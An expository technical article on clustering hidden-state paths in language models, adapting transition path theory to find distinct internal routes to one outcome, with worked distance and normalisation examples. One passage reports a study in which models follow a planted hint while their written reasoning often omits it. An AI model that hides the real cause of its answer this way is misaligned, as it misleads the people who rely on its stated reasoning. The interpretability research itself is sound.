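# Clustering hidden-state paths to find the different routes by which a language model reaches one behaviour

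## What it means for a model to reach one behaviour by different routes

Clustering hidden-state paths is a method for studying how a language model arrives at what it writes. Researchers run the model many times, keep the runs that end in the same behaviour, and record the numbers the model computed during each one. They sort these recordings into groups without deciding in advance what the groups are. If the recordings fall into separate groups, the model may have more than one internal process for producing that behaviour.

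A model may refuse a request because of its subject or because of a single alarming word, and give the same apology either way. A model can also reach the same multiple-choice answer by different routes. To set up such a case, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint favouring some option, such as a remark that an expert had picked it. When a model chose the hinted option, they used its answer to the plain version to tell whether it would have given that answer anyway ("aligned") or had switched to follow the hint ("motivated"). The final letter is the same in both cases, and the written reasoning often doesn't mention the hint.

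### Hidden states, layer paths and token paths

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then revises the vectors through a series of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models in the hint experiment, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

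Each layer revises by adding. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $f_\ell$ is that layer's contribution. (This is shorthand. The contribution also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the layer reads through a component called attention.) The running total is the *residual stream*, a term that comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Since every layer adds to the same total, all the hidden states of one token are points in one space, and it makes sense to draw a line through them. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, analyse inference this way, as a sequence $(h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L)$.

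A *layer path* is that sequence at one token position within one forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers). A *token path* stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the model writes. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call layer paths "vertical" and token paths "horizontal". They point out that every layer has its own weights, so the rule that takes one state to the next changes at each step of a layer path. Along a token path, the model applies the same rule at every step.

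In a forward pass, the prompt determines the layer path. Running the same prompt again gives the same path, apart from rounding differences that depend on how the hardware batches its work. These differences are usually tiny, though Jaca and colleagues cite work in which they made outputs diverge. A collection of different layer paths therefore has to come from different prompts, and any groups among the paths may turn out to be groups of prompts.

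Token paths also vary because models usually draw each token at random from the predicted probabilities. A single prompt can therefore yield thousands of token paths, which lets researchers study them while holding the prompt's wording constant. But each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so small differences can grow. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes that the model computes hidden states for the prompt under a fixed context, but computes those for generated text under a context that increasingly consists of its own output. Jaca and colleagues added random perturbations of a fixed small size to a prompt's vectors, let the model continue deterministically, and found that neighbouring token paths separated in sudden jumps while staying within a bounded region. Two token paths may therefore end up far apart after starting from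 a trivial difference, so the distance between them is weak evidence that the model was doing two different things.

### One bundle or several

We call the behaviour under study the *outcome* and the recorded paths that reach it the *path ensemble*. The problem is to decide whether these paths form one bundle, possibly a wide one, or several.

Two dimensions are enough to show why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose every path starts at $(0,0)$ and ends at $(2,0)$, with $x$ rising steadily. A coin toss $s = \pm 1$ decides the side:

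$$y = s\,x(2-x).$$

Halfway along, at $x = 1$, half the paths are at $y = +1$ and half at $y = -1$. The average of $y$ is zero at every $x$, so the average path is the straight line $y = 0$, which no path touches between the two ends. At the midpoint, this line is one unit away from every path. Someone who averages the hidden states of all refusals at each layer and studies the result as "the refusal path" could likewise be studying a path that no refusal follows.

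Measuring the spread as well does not help much. At $x = 1$ the variance of $y$ is 1, and a single broad bundle, normally distributed around $y = 0$ with standard deviation 1, has the same mean and the same variance. The difference is in the shape. In the single bundle the area around $y = 0$ is the most crowded part, and in the two-sided ensemble it is empty. (In numbers, the average of $y^4$ is 3 for the first and 1 for the second.)

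The coordinate $x$ records how far a path has progressed. It has the same value on both sides at every moment, so no calculation that uses only $x$ can recover the result of the coin toss.

It also matters that the clustering groups whole paths. Pooling the points from all the paths and clustering those would probably give groups such as "start", "upper middle", "lower middle" and "end", which are places, not routes. Different sets of routes can also pass through the same places. Suppose all paths pass two checkpoints, and at each one half of them are at $+1$ and half at $-1$. There are two routes if every path keeps its side, and four if paths switch sides at random between the checkpoints. The states at each checkpoint have the same distribution in both cases, so only the pairing of earlier with later states distinguishes them.

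The hint experiment has a real example of what a single snapshot can miss. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, which are small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to recover which option the hint had favoured. For the model Qwen-3-8B on one benchmark, with the expert hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the written reasoning, fell towards the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and was back at 0.95 near the end. Hidden states from the middle alone would have suggested that the hint had dropped out of the process. (It may have remained available elsewhere, since attention can go back to the prompt at any time.)

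### Reaction channels and the committor

The idea of sorting paths by route comes from chemistry, where a molecule may change from one stable shape to another through several *reaction channels*. For a long time, the standard theory was transition-state theory, in use since the 1930s, which calculates the rate of change from how often the system crosses a surface between the starting state and the end state. Metzner, Schütte and Vanden-Eijnden (2006) explain in *Illustration of transition path theory on a collection of simple examples* that this rate gives very little information about how the change happens.

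Transition path sampling instead collected the paths themselves. According to *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026), the method needs no progress coordinate in advance, but it needs definitions of the two end states and a model of the dynamics. Each path is a stretch of trajectory that leaves the starting state A and reaches the end state B without returning to A. Together, these paths make up the path ensemble.

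Collecting the paths is not enough to identify the routes. In *Transition-Path Theory and Path-Finding Algorithms for the Study of Rare Events*, E and Vanden-Eijnden (2010) compare the problem to a random walker in a maze. Even the walks that reach the exit spend most of their time in dead ends, and reading them one by one does not reveal the way out. Their transition path theory, set out in *Towards a Theory of Transition Paths* (2006), provides the statistics for such an ensemble of paths.

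Its central quantity is the *committor*, $q(z)$, the probability that a process now in state $z$ will reach B before A. It measures progress from 0 at A to 1 at B. *Following the Committor Flow* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the one-dimensional coordinate that most researchers regard as the most informative. Yet states on different routes can have the same committor value, so it may be impossible to tell the route from that value.

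Metzner and colleagues study a particle moving at random in a landscape with two deep wells, one on the left and one on the right. Two channels connect the wells. The upper channel has lower barriers but passes through a shallow third well, while the lower channel is direct but has a higher barrier. Because the landscape is symmetric, the committor is exactly one half along the vertical line midway between the wells, in both channels. Most successful paths take the upper channel at low temperature and the lower channel at high temperature, yet the committor looks nearly the same at both temperatures.

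There are two reasons for this. The first is that the committor maps many states to one number, so states in different channels with equal odds of arrival become indistinguishable. The second is that it is a conditional probability: it gives the odds for a particle that is already at some point, and carries no information about how many particles pass through that point. To recover the channels, transition path theory combines it with the traffic. For the simplest kind of dynamics, with equal friction in every direction, the net flow of successful paths is

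$$J(z) \propto e^{-\beta V(z)}\, \nabla q(z),$$

where $V$ is the energy at $z$ and $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature. The exponential factor measures how often the particle visits each place, and the flow $J$ shows which channel carries the paths. Evans, Cameron and Tiwary (2022), in *Computing committors via Mahalanobis diffusion maps with enhanced sampling data*, draw the same distinction: they treat the committor as an optimal coordinate and still turn to the flow to see the mechanism.

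Singh and Limmer (2023), in *Variational deep learning of equilibrium transition path ensembles*, use a landscape similar to the coin-toss example, with channels near $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. By their formula, the energy is 6 times the typical thermal energy at the middle of either channel and 12 times at the point between them. The average path would pass through that point, which is about 400 times less likely than the middle of either channel. They found that both $x$ and $y$ affect whether the transition happens and that $x$ contributes more, but by symmetry only $y$ distinguishes one channel from the other.

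In practice, chemists identify the channels from whole paths. For another two-channel model, *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026) averages $y - x$ over the points of a path near the barrier and assigns the path to the upper channel if the average is positive. Chen, Tang and colleagues start from states with a committor near one half, trace a path from each back to A and on to B, and cluster the traced paths. They also merge clusters when simulated trajectories pass freely between them, to avoid splitting one channel into two. For trialanine, a small peptide, they found 21 pathways where earlier work had found five.

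### How much of this carries over to language models

The committor applies well to token paths. We can estimate it by having the model continue the text so far many times and counting how often the outcome appears. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) does nearly this, estimating the distribution of final answers across sampled continuations at each token. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) use the committor by name for masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks over several rounds. They prove that, under the model's ordinary decoding, the committor's expected value after the next step equals its present value. The same holds for ordinary token-by-token sampling, so the committor changes only through the random choice of tokens.

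Along a layer path, the committor computed from everything the model holds at each layer stays constant, because no random draw happens inside a forward pass. How well a probe can predict the outcome from one hidden state across many prompts does change from layer to layer. This accuracy is useful to measure, but it depends on the probe and the set of prompts as well as the model. Even a probe that predicts refusal perfectly may, like the committor, give the same value to two refusals that came about in different ways.

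Other parts of the theory do not transfer either. The formula for $J$ assumes a system that moves back and forth between A and B indefinitely, with a known energy at every point. Text generation does not move back and forth in this way, and its states have no known energy. Molecules also all start in the same state A, whereas layer paths from different prompts start in different places. A difference between paths that is present at the start and persists may be unrelated to how the model produces the outcome.

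### Descriptive and causal routes

A *route*, in the descriptive sense, is a set of paths that reach the same outcome through shared intermediate states. A causal claim adds that these paths share a mechanism that other paths to the same outcome do not use. The geometry of the paths can support the descriptive claim, but the causal claim requires evidence from an intervention.

The hint experiment provides both causal and correlational evidence. Removing the hint is an intervention on the prompt, and because the models always picked their most probable token, random sampling could not explain a changed answer. The hint was therefore a cause of the motivated answers. The evidence from inside the models is correlational. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes could distinguish motivated cases from the other hinted cases with a score of 65 to 82%, where guessing gives 50%. Mirtaheri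 and Belkin leave open whether the features behind those scores help cause the behaviour. In the narrower contrast between motivated and aligned answers, a probe might succeed just by detecting that the hint conflicts with the answer the question itself suggests, whether or not a separate mechanism handles the conflict.

Routes may also differ in when the model settles on its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, present evidence that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. Some correct answers may therefore be settled before the written reasoning begins, while others depend on it.

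Chen, Plaat and van Stein took internal features from runs in which a model reasoned step by step through mathematics problems and swapped them into runs without such reasoning. This significantly raised the probability of the answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The features therefore affect the larger model's answers, but they may not mark a separate route, since a feature can raise the probability of an answer in every run.

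The coin-toss example shows why that further question is difficult. If we move a path from the upper side to the lower side at $x = 1$, it still ends at $(2,0)$ because both sides lead there, so a test that measures only the outcome will detect no effect. To show that the two sides work by different mechanisms, we have to disable something on the upper side and find that the upper paths no longer reach $(2,0)$ while the lower paths still do.

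## Recording hidden-state paths and making them comparable

A clustering result depends on which runs researchers count as having the outcome, which hidden states they keep from each run, and how they scale the numbers. A poor choice can create groups unrelated to routes or hide real routes.

### Labelling the outcome

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) follows a common convention and counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". Responses that help with part of a request are harder to label. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted responses by hand, and their agreement was 97% for refusals but only 49% for partial refusals, which made up about a tenth of the sample. If partial refusals are included in the ensemble, they may well form their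 own cluster, which would represent a different outcome rather than a second route to refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a third label, "ambiguous", for replies that neither refuse nor answer, such as a request for missing text. A study of routes could leave these replies out.

Hallucinations are harder to label. Many studies label an answer as a hallucination when it scores too low on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), annotators judged 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. They found that only 40% of the answers labelled as hallucinations using ROUGE were wrong, compared with 74% for the model judge. Both methods would probably do better on ordinary answers. Still, with labels like these, the clearest division among the "hallucinations" could be between wrong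 answers and right answers in unusual words.

Replies such as "I don't know" also need a labelling rule. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers. For clustering, it seems safer to treat them as a separate outcome, because a cluster of these replies could otherwise be mistaken for a route to hallucination.

### Many prompts, many samples, or both

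Paths from many prompts may group by prompt, while samples of one prompt differ only after the first drawn token. Drawing several samples from each of many prompts is a compromise. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* has eight completions for each of 461 prompts. We can then subtract each prompt's average token path from its own samples, which removes whatever stays constant for that prompt, including much of the effect of its subject and wording. This also removes any route that a prompt triggers every time, so what remains can only show routes that vary between samples of the same prompt.

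### Token position and pooling

The same runs can fall into different groups depending on the token at which researchers read the hidden states. Chat models wrap the user's instruction in a template, which adds a few marker tokens after it. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template in three chat models. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which average was closer to the hidden states for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

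At the last instruction token, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model had accepted were mostly closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for accepted harmless ones, so states there group by harmfulness. At the last template token, a few tokens later, they were closer to the states for accepted harmless requests, so states there group by the model's decision. In Llama 2, this second pattern appeared only in the later layers. Clustering refusals at the instruction token may therefore separate harmful requests from harmless ones, while clustering them at the template token may produce a single group.

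Researchers can average over many tokens instead of choosing one, which is called mean pooling. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector, using 17 concepts and three models. It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to a random one without it. The last token scored 0.764, and the best method, which pools over windows of tokens, scored 0.780. The gap was wider on concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.04 and 0.11.

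Whether averaging helps also depends on whether the model generated the text or received it in the prompt. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* gave Qwen3-14B image captions and tested how well the similarities between its hidden states matched the similarities between the images. Averaging the states over generated tokens gave a better match than the state at any single token. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did no better than using the best single tokens near the prompt's end.

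These tests measure how much of a text's content a vector retains, but routes also depend on the order of the states. Averaging discards that order, so a token path that goes up and then down can have the same average as one that goes down and then up.

Averaging over tokens can also create groups that reflect only prompt length. In many models the first token's state has a very large norm (the length of the vector). Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found a 310-fold spike in this norm at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose the first token has norm 310 and all the others have norm 1. The first token then contributes a vector of length 31 to the mean in a 10-token prompt and 15.5 in a 20-token prompt, while the other tokens together never contribute more than 1. Llama's first token is the same marker in every prompt, and its state cannot depend on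 what follows, so its contribution always has the same direction and shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The averaged states would therefore be ordered by prompt length. Leaving the first token out, or scaling every token's state to norm 1 before averaging, avoids this. For Gemma-3-12b, the scaling alone reversed the sign of Gahtan and colleagues' main result, which compares the similarity between a model's layers to a theoretical reference value.

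### Layers and segments

A path's neighbours depend on which layers researchers include. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, passed 2,048 web texts through 24 models and listed each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. The lists tended to change with depth. For one article about ice climbing, the lists from layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no text in common. Many of the layer 10 neighbours ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter, so a cluster built on such layers might reflect a stock phrase.

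*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) leaves out the last layers because the last token's state there should mostly point towards the answer the model is about to give. If every path in an ensemble ends in the same answer, those layers would make all the paths look alike. If the paths all end in refusals, the last layers might only separate those that start with "I" from those that start with "Sorry".

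Token paths also need to be cut into steps. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) keeps every token, which preserves detail, but part of each step then reflects only which word came next. Using sentences as steps smooths that out but makes the steps depend on writing style. Fixed windows have equal lengths but can split a reasoning step in two, and longer answers produce more windows.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) compares runs of unequal length by interpolating each one onto a common scale of relative position. Token 50 of a 100-token answer then lines up with token 500 of a 1,000-token answer. This works if both answers go through the same stages and spend the same proportion of their length on each. The Qwen3-14B generations typically moved from a generic preamble to repeating the prompt, then to recall and a specific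 description. If one run has a long preamble, interpolation may match it with another run's recall, and a difference in pace will look like a difference in route.

### Putting layers on a common scale

The norm of a hidden state usually grows with depth. According to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, it grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or about eightfold over 48 layers. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a mean norm of about 940 at layer 0 and 42,900 at the last layer of a 46-layer Gemma model.

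The hidden state grows because each layer adds its output to it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the state tends to get longer when these outputs point partly in the direction it already has. Each layer normalises its input first, so its computation depends far more on the state's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out.

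A distance between paths has no such normalisation. Let $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the states of two paths at layer $\ell$. The plain squared distance is

$$D^2 = \sum_\ell \lVert a_\ell - b_\ell \rVert^2 .$$

In the Gemma model, the same relative difference counts about 2,000 times as much at the last layer as at layer 0. Three remedies are common.

*Per-layer standardising* divides by the typical spread at each layer:

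$$D^2_{\text{std}} = \sum_\ell \frac{\lVert a_\ell - b_\ell \rVert^2}{s_\ell^2},$$

where $s_\ell^2$ is the average squared distance of the paths from their mean at layer $\ell$. *Cosine distance* compares directions only:

$$D_{\cos} = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \frac{a_\ell \cdot b_\ell}{\lVert a_\ell\rVert\,\lVert b_\ell\rVert}\right).$$

*Whitening* measures the difference along each direction in units of the ensemble's own spread in that direction:

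$$D^2_{\text{wh}} = \sum_\ell (a_\ell - b_\ell)^\top C_\ell^{-1} (a_\ell - b_\ell),$$

where $C_\ell$ is the covariance matrix of the states at layer $\ell$.

Consider three paths through three layers, with two numbers per state. Is Q or R the nearest neighbour of P?

| Layer | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (6, 8) | (10, 0) |
| 3 | (100, 0) | (100, 0) | (96, 28) |

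Suppose these paths belong to a large ensemble with spreads $s_\ell$ of 0.5, 5 and 50. The two coordinates have equal variance in layer 1 (0.125 each) and layer 2 (12.5 each). In layer 3, the variance is 2,451 in the first coordinate and 49 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated.

| Distance | P to Q | P to R | Nearest to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 9.0 | 28.3 | Q |
| Standardised | 2.5 | 0.6 | R |
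| Cosine | 0.80 | 0.04 | R |
| Whitened | 3.6 | 4.0 | Q |

Without scaling, R's modest turn in layer 3 outweighs the large differences between P and Q in the first two layers. Standardising or using cosine distance reverses this. With whitening, R's turn again outweighs those differences, because it lies in a direction in which paths hardly vary at that layer, so its 28 units amount to four standard deviations. Amplifying the second coordinate this way is appropriate only if it carries a route rather than noise, and the numbers alone are not enough to determine which it carries.

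Each remedy has a weakness. Standardising treats all directions within a layer alike. Cosine distance is sensitive to anything the states have in common. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the last hidden states of different prompts have an average cosine of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral but about 0.8 in Pythia, where most distances therefore fall within a narrow range. A few very large coordinates can also dominate the cosine. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) gives this known problem as a reason to prefer a measure that takes variance into account.

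Whitening uses the inverse of $C_\ell$, which doesn't exist when there are too few paths. With 500 paths in 4,096 dimensions, for example, the ensemble has no variance in most directions. The usual fix is to replace $C_\ell$ with $C_\ell + \lambda I$, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction. The analyst has to choose $\lambda$, and a large value brings back the plain distance within each layer.

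Within a single layer, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance often matters less. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated norms in seven models, so states at one layer differ mainly in direction. Furuya and Tanimura used the average change between neighbouring tokens to predict whether Qwen3-8B had solved a school mathematics problem. The AUROC was 0.82 with Euclidean distance and 0.16 with cosine similarity. Similarity falls as distance rises, so 0.16 is equivalent to 0.84 with the direction reversed, and the two measures predicted about equally well.

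Researchers who already know the correct groups can use them to test combinations of distance and normalisation, as *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) does with eight combinations at every layer. A search for unknown routes has no known groups to check against, so the best substitute is probably to repeat the clustering under several scalings and distrust groups that appear under only one.

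### What principal components can discard

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so researchers often reduce the number before clustering. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers keep the first few directions, often enough to cover 90 or 99% of the variance.

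Suppose one direction reflects the subject of the prompt and has variance 100, while another is +1 on one route and −1 on the other and has variance 1. The first principal component then covers 99% of the variance but contains no information about the route. If we keep only enough components to cover 99% of the variance, we discard the direction that separates the routes.

Coordinates with very large values make this worse. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) links them to cases where one or two components account for 50 to 90% of the variance. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models with such coordinates, has activations of around 8,000, while those of Llama-3-8B stay below about 40.

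Another option is to keep the components that matter for the output. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut the states of GPT-2 medium down to their leading components after every layer and measured how far the predicted next-token probabilities moved. With 256 of the 1,024 components, the error was about 10% of the difference between unrelated texts. This is a sensible test for prediction, but a reduction that passes it can still lose the difference between routes. Two routes may lead to the same output, so removing the direction that separates them might not change the prediction.

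### The shape of ordinary paths

To see what layer paths look like in general, Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks, passed thousands of them through GPT-2 medium, and recorded the last token's state after each of the 24 layers. The paths formed a tight bundle around a common average. The bundle's principal directions turned gradually with depth, so it follows a curved surface of about 256 dimensions.

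The motion was regular enough to forecast. The researchers predicted the states at a later layer by taking the states at an earlier one and rotating and stretching them as the whole bundle rotates and stretches. A linear classifier distinguished the predicted states from the true ones with 46 to 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The prediction errors were close to Gaussian (bell-shaped), and their variance grew by about 20% per layer. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models behaved similarly, except at the last layer of Mistral and of the Llama 3.2 models.

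I would not conclude from the Gaussian errors that the bundle has no routes inside it. The chunks share no outcome, and a split along one direction could spread over 1,024 coordinates without visibly changing the shape of any one coordinate's distribution. In another of their tests, strings of random tokens followed a path close to that of real language, yet a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer, so paths that lie close together can still form distinct groups.

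Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, compared different kinds of prompt in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens in five families, and mostly averaged the hidden states over tokens. They measured a path's length by adding up the lengths of its steps, $\sum_\ell \lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert$, and its curvature as the average angle between consecutive steps.

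Paths for multi-step reasoning prompts turned by an average of 41 to 48 degrees per layer, depending on the model, compared with 15 to 18 degrees for prompts with small variations in wording. With random weights, the difference between prompt families almost vanished. Prompts from the same category, such as animals, also moved closer together in the middle and later layers, relative to their distance from other prompts. An index of this convergence peaked at 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 with shuffled category labels.

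These results show that trained models move the hidden states of different prompts differently, but the cause is less certain. None of the controls holds prompt length or wording fixed, and averaging over so few tokens gives a lot of weight to the first token, whose hidden state is unusually large. The finding that an ambiguous word's paths move further apart in deeper layers when its contexts differ also needs checking, because a figure caption attributes a ratio to "mock data".

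### Subtracting the mean path

If all paths share a large common motion, the differences between routes are small departures from it. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text lies in these departures. To isolate them, we compute the mean path of the $N$ runs and subtract it layer by layer:

$$m_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell^{(i)}, \qquad \delta_\ell^{(i)} = h_\ell^{(i)} - m_\ell .$$

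Subtracting the mean leaves Euclidean, standardised and whitened distances unchanged, because the mean cancels in the difference between two paths. Cosine distance, however, changes a lot. For example, the states $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which lie on either side of the mean $(10, 0)$, have a cosine of 0.98, so they look almost identical. After subtraction they become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, with a cosine of −1.

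The mean depends on how common each route is. If 90% of paths are at +1 in some direction and 10% are at −1, the mean is 0.8. Majority paths then differ from the mean by only 0.2 in that direction, and noise in the other dimensions can easily outweigh this difference. After centering, two majority paths may have a cosine near zero even though they follow the same route, while the minority paths, which differ from the mean by −1.8, look like a compact group.

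## Measuring the distance between two paths and grouping by it

Once the hidden states have a common scale, we can compare whole paths. Let $P = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$ and $Q = (q_1, \dots, q_m)$ be two paths, and let $d(p, q)$ be the distance between two states, scaled in one of the ways described above. A path distance combines many values of $d$ into one number. Several path distances exist, and two paths that are close by one can be far apart by another.

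### Six path distances

The *layer-by-layer distance* compares the first state with the first, the second with the second, and so on:

$$D_{\text{layer}}(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} d(p_k, q_k).$$

The sum requires paths of equal length. Many researchers divide it by $n$, which does not affect which paths are nearest to each other. *CLUE* (2025) uses such an average to judge whether a language model has solved a problem. It checks whether a new run is closer to the average of correct runs or to the average of incorrect ones. Labels define those two groups in advance, so the method classifies runs and does not look for unknown routes.

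*Dynamic time warping* allows for differences in speed. It comes from speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different rates. The method repeats states in either path until both have the same length, choosing the repetitions that give the smallest total mismatch. *Dynamic Time Warping in the Low-Distance Regime* (2026) illustrates this with the strings aab and aba. Repeating one letter in each gives aabb and aaba, which differ in one place, so the distance is 1.

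For hidden states, an alignment $\pi$ is a list of matched positions $(i,j)$. It starts at $(1,1)$, ends at $(n,m)$, skips no state and never moves backwards on either path. The warping cost is the smallest total over all alignments:

$$D_{\text{warp}}(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} d(p_i, q_j).$$

We don't have to try every alignment. We can fill in a table cell by cell with

$$C(i,j) = d(p_i,q_j) + \min\{C(i-1,j),\; C(i,j-1),\; C(i-1,j-1)\},$$

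and the last cell, $C(n,m)$, is the answer. To prevent extreme alignments, researchers often allow only matches with $|i-j| \le w$, a limit that *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses and that also shortens the calculation.

The *discrete Fréchet distance* considers the same alignments but counts only the worst match in each:

$$D_{F}(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \max_{(i,j)\in\pi} d(p_i, q_j).$$

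The Fréchet distance between two paths is usually explained by imagining a man walking along one path and his dog along the other. They can vary their speed but can't turn back, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both reach the end.

The *Hausdorff distance* does without an alignment. It finds the nearest neighbour of every state on the other path and returns the largest of these distances:

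$$D_{H}(P,Q) = \max\Big\{\max_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q} d(p,q),\; \max_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P} d(p,q)\Big\}.$$

Its *averaged form* replaces each outer maximum with a mean:

$$D_{\bar H}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q} d(p,q) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P} d(p,q)\Big).$$

*String similarity* starts by dividing the space of states into regions. Bogetti, Leung and Chong (2023), in *LPATH*, give each region a symbol and write a path as the string of regions it visits. Let $A$ and $B$ be two such strings, and let $L$ be the length of the longest series of symbols that appears in both in the same order, gaps allowed. The similarity is

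$$S(A,B) = \frac{2L}{|A| + |B| - \tfrac{1}{2}\big||A|-|B|\big|},$$

and the distance is $1 - S$. The last term in the denominator helps when one string is much longer. If a string of three symbols appears whole inside a string of 17, this term raises their similarity from 0.30 to 0.46.

### The same states in a different order

The paths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 2, 1, 3, where each state is a single number, contain the same states with the middle two swapped.

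| Distance | Value for the two paths | Respects order | Allows different lengths | One stray state can decide the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Warping | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Discrete Fréchet | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hausdorff | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Averaged Hausdorff | 0 | no | yes | no |
| String | 0.25 | yes | yes | no |

The Hausdorff distance is 0 because every state has an exact copy somewhere on the other path. The warping distance is 2 because an alignment that matches 1 with 1 would have to go backwards to match 2 with 2. Each 2 is instead matched with a state one unit away, and these two mismatches add up to 2. The Fréchet distance is 1 because the largest single mismatch in the best alignment is 1. For the strings, the longest shared subsequence has three symbols (0, 1, 3 or 0, 2, 3), so the distance is $1 - 6/8 = 0.25$.

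A second example, which shows the effect of outliers, compares a straight path of 100 evenly spaced states with two others. One runs parallel to it, 1 unit to the side. The other coincides with it except at one step, where it jumps 10 units sideways. The layer-by-layer distance and warping both put the parallel path much further away, at 100 against 10. The Fréchet and Hausdorff distances put the path with the jump further away, at 10 against 1. If the jump is noise and the constant offset marks a route, these two distances will give the jump far too much weight. The averaged form keeps the parallel path at 1 and puts the path with the jump below 0.1.

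No distance is right for every purpose. Two routes might differ only briefly, for instance at one token where the model detects an alarming word. Averaging over a long path would hide this difference, but the Fréchet distance would capture it.

### From distances to groups

To group $N$ paths, we compute the distance between every pair and arrange the results in a matrix. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or 79,800 for 400 paths. If each path has 1,000 tokens, warping without a limit needs a million comparisons of hidden states for each pair and about 80 billion for the whole matrix.

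*Hierarchical clustering* begins with every path as its own group. It merges the two closest groups, recalculates the distances from the merged group to the others, and repeats until only one group remains. Take four paths:

- W: 0, 1, 2, 3
- X: 0, 1, 2.4, 3
- Y: 0, 2, 1, 3
- Z: 0, 2.1, 1, 3

W and X take the middle states in one order, Y and Z in the other. The layer-by-layer distances are:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
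|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| X | 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Y | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Z | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Y and Z merge first, at 0.1, and W and X merge next, at 0.4. The distance between the two resulting groups depends on a rule called the *linkage*. Average linkage takes the mean of the four distances between members, $(2.0 + 2.1 + 2.4 + 2.5)/4 = 2.25$. Single linkage takes the smallest, 2.0, and complete linkage the largest, 2.5. A tree diagram called a *dendrogram* shows each merge at a height equal to the distance between the merged groups. Cutting the average-linkage tree anywhere between 0.4 and 2.25 gives the groups {W, X} and {Y, Z}.

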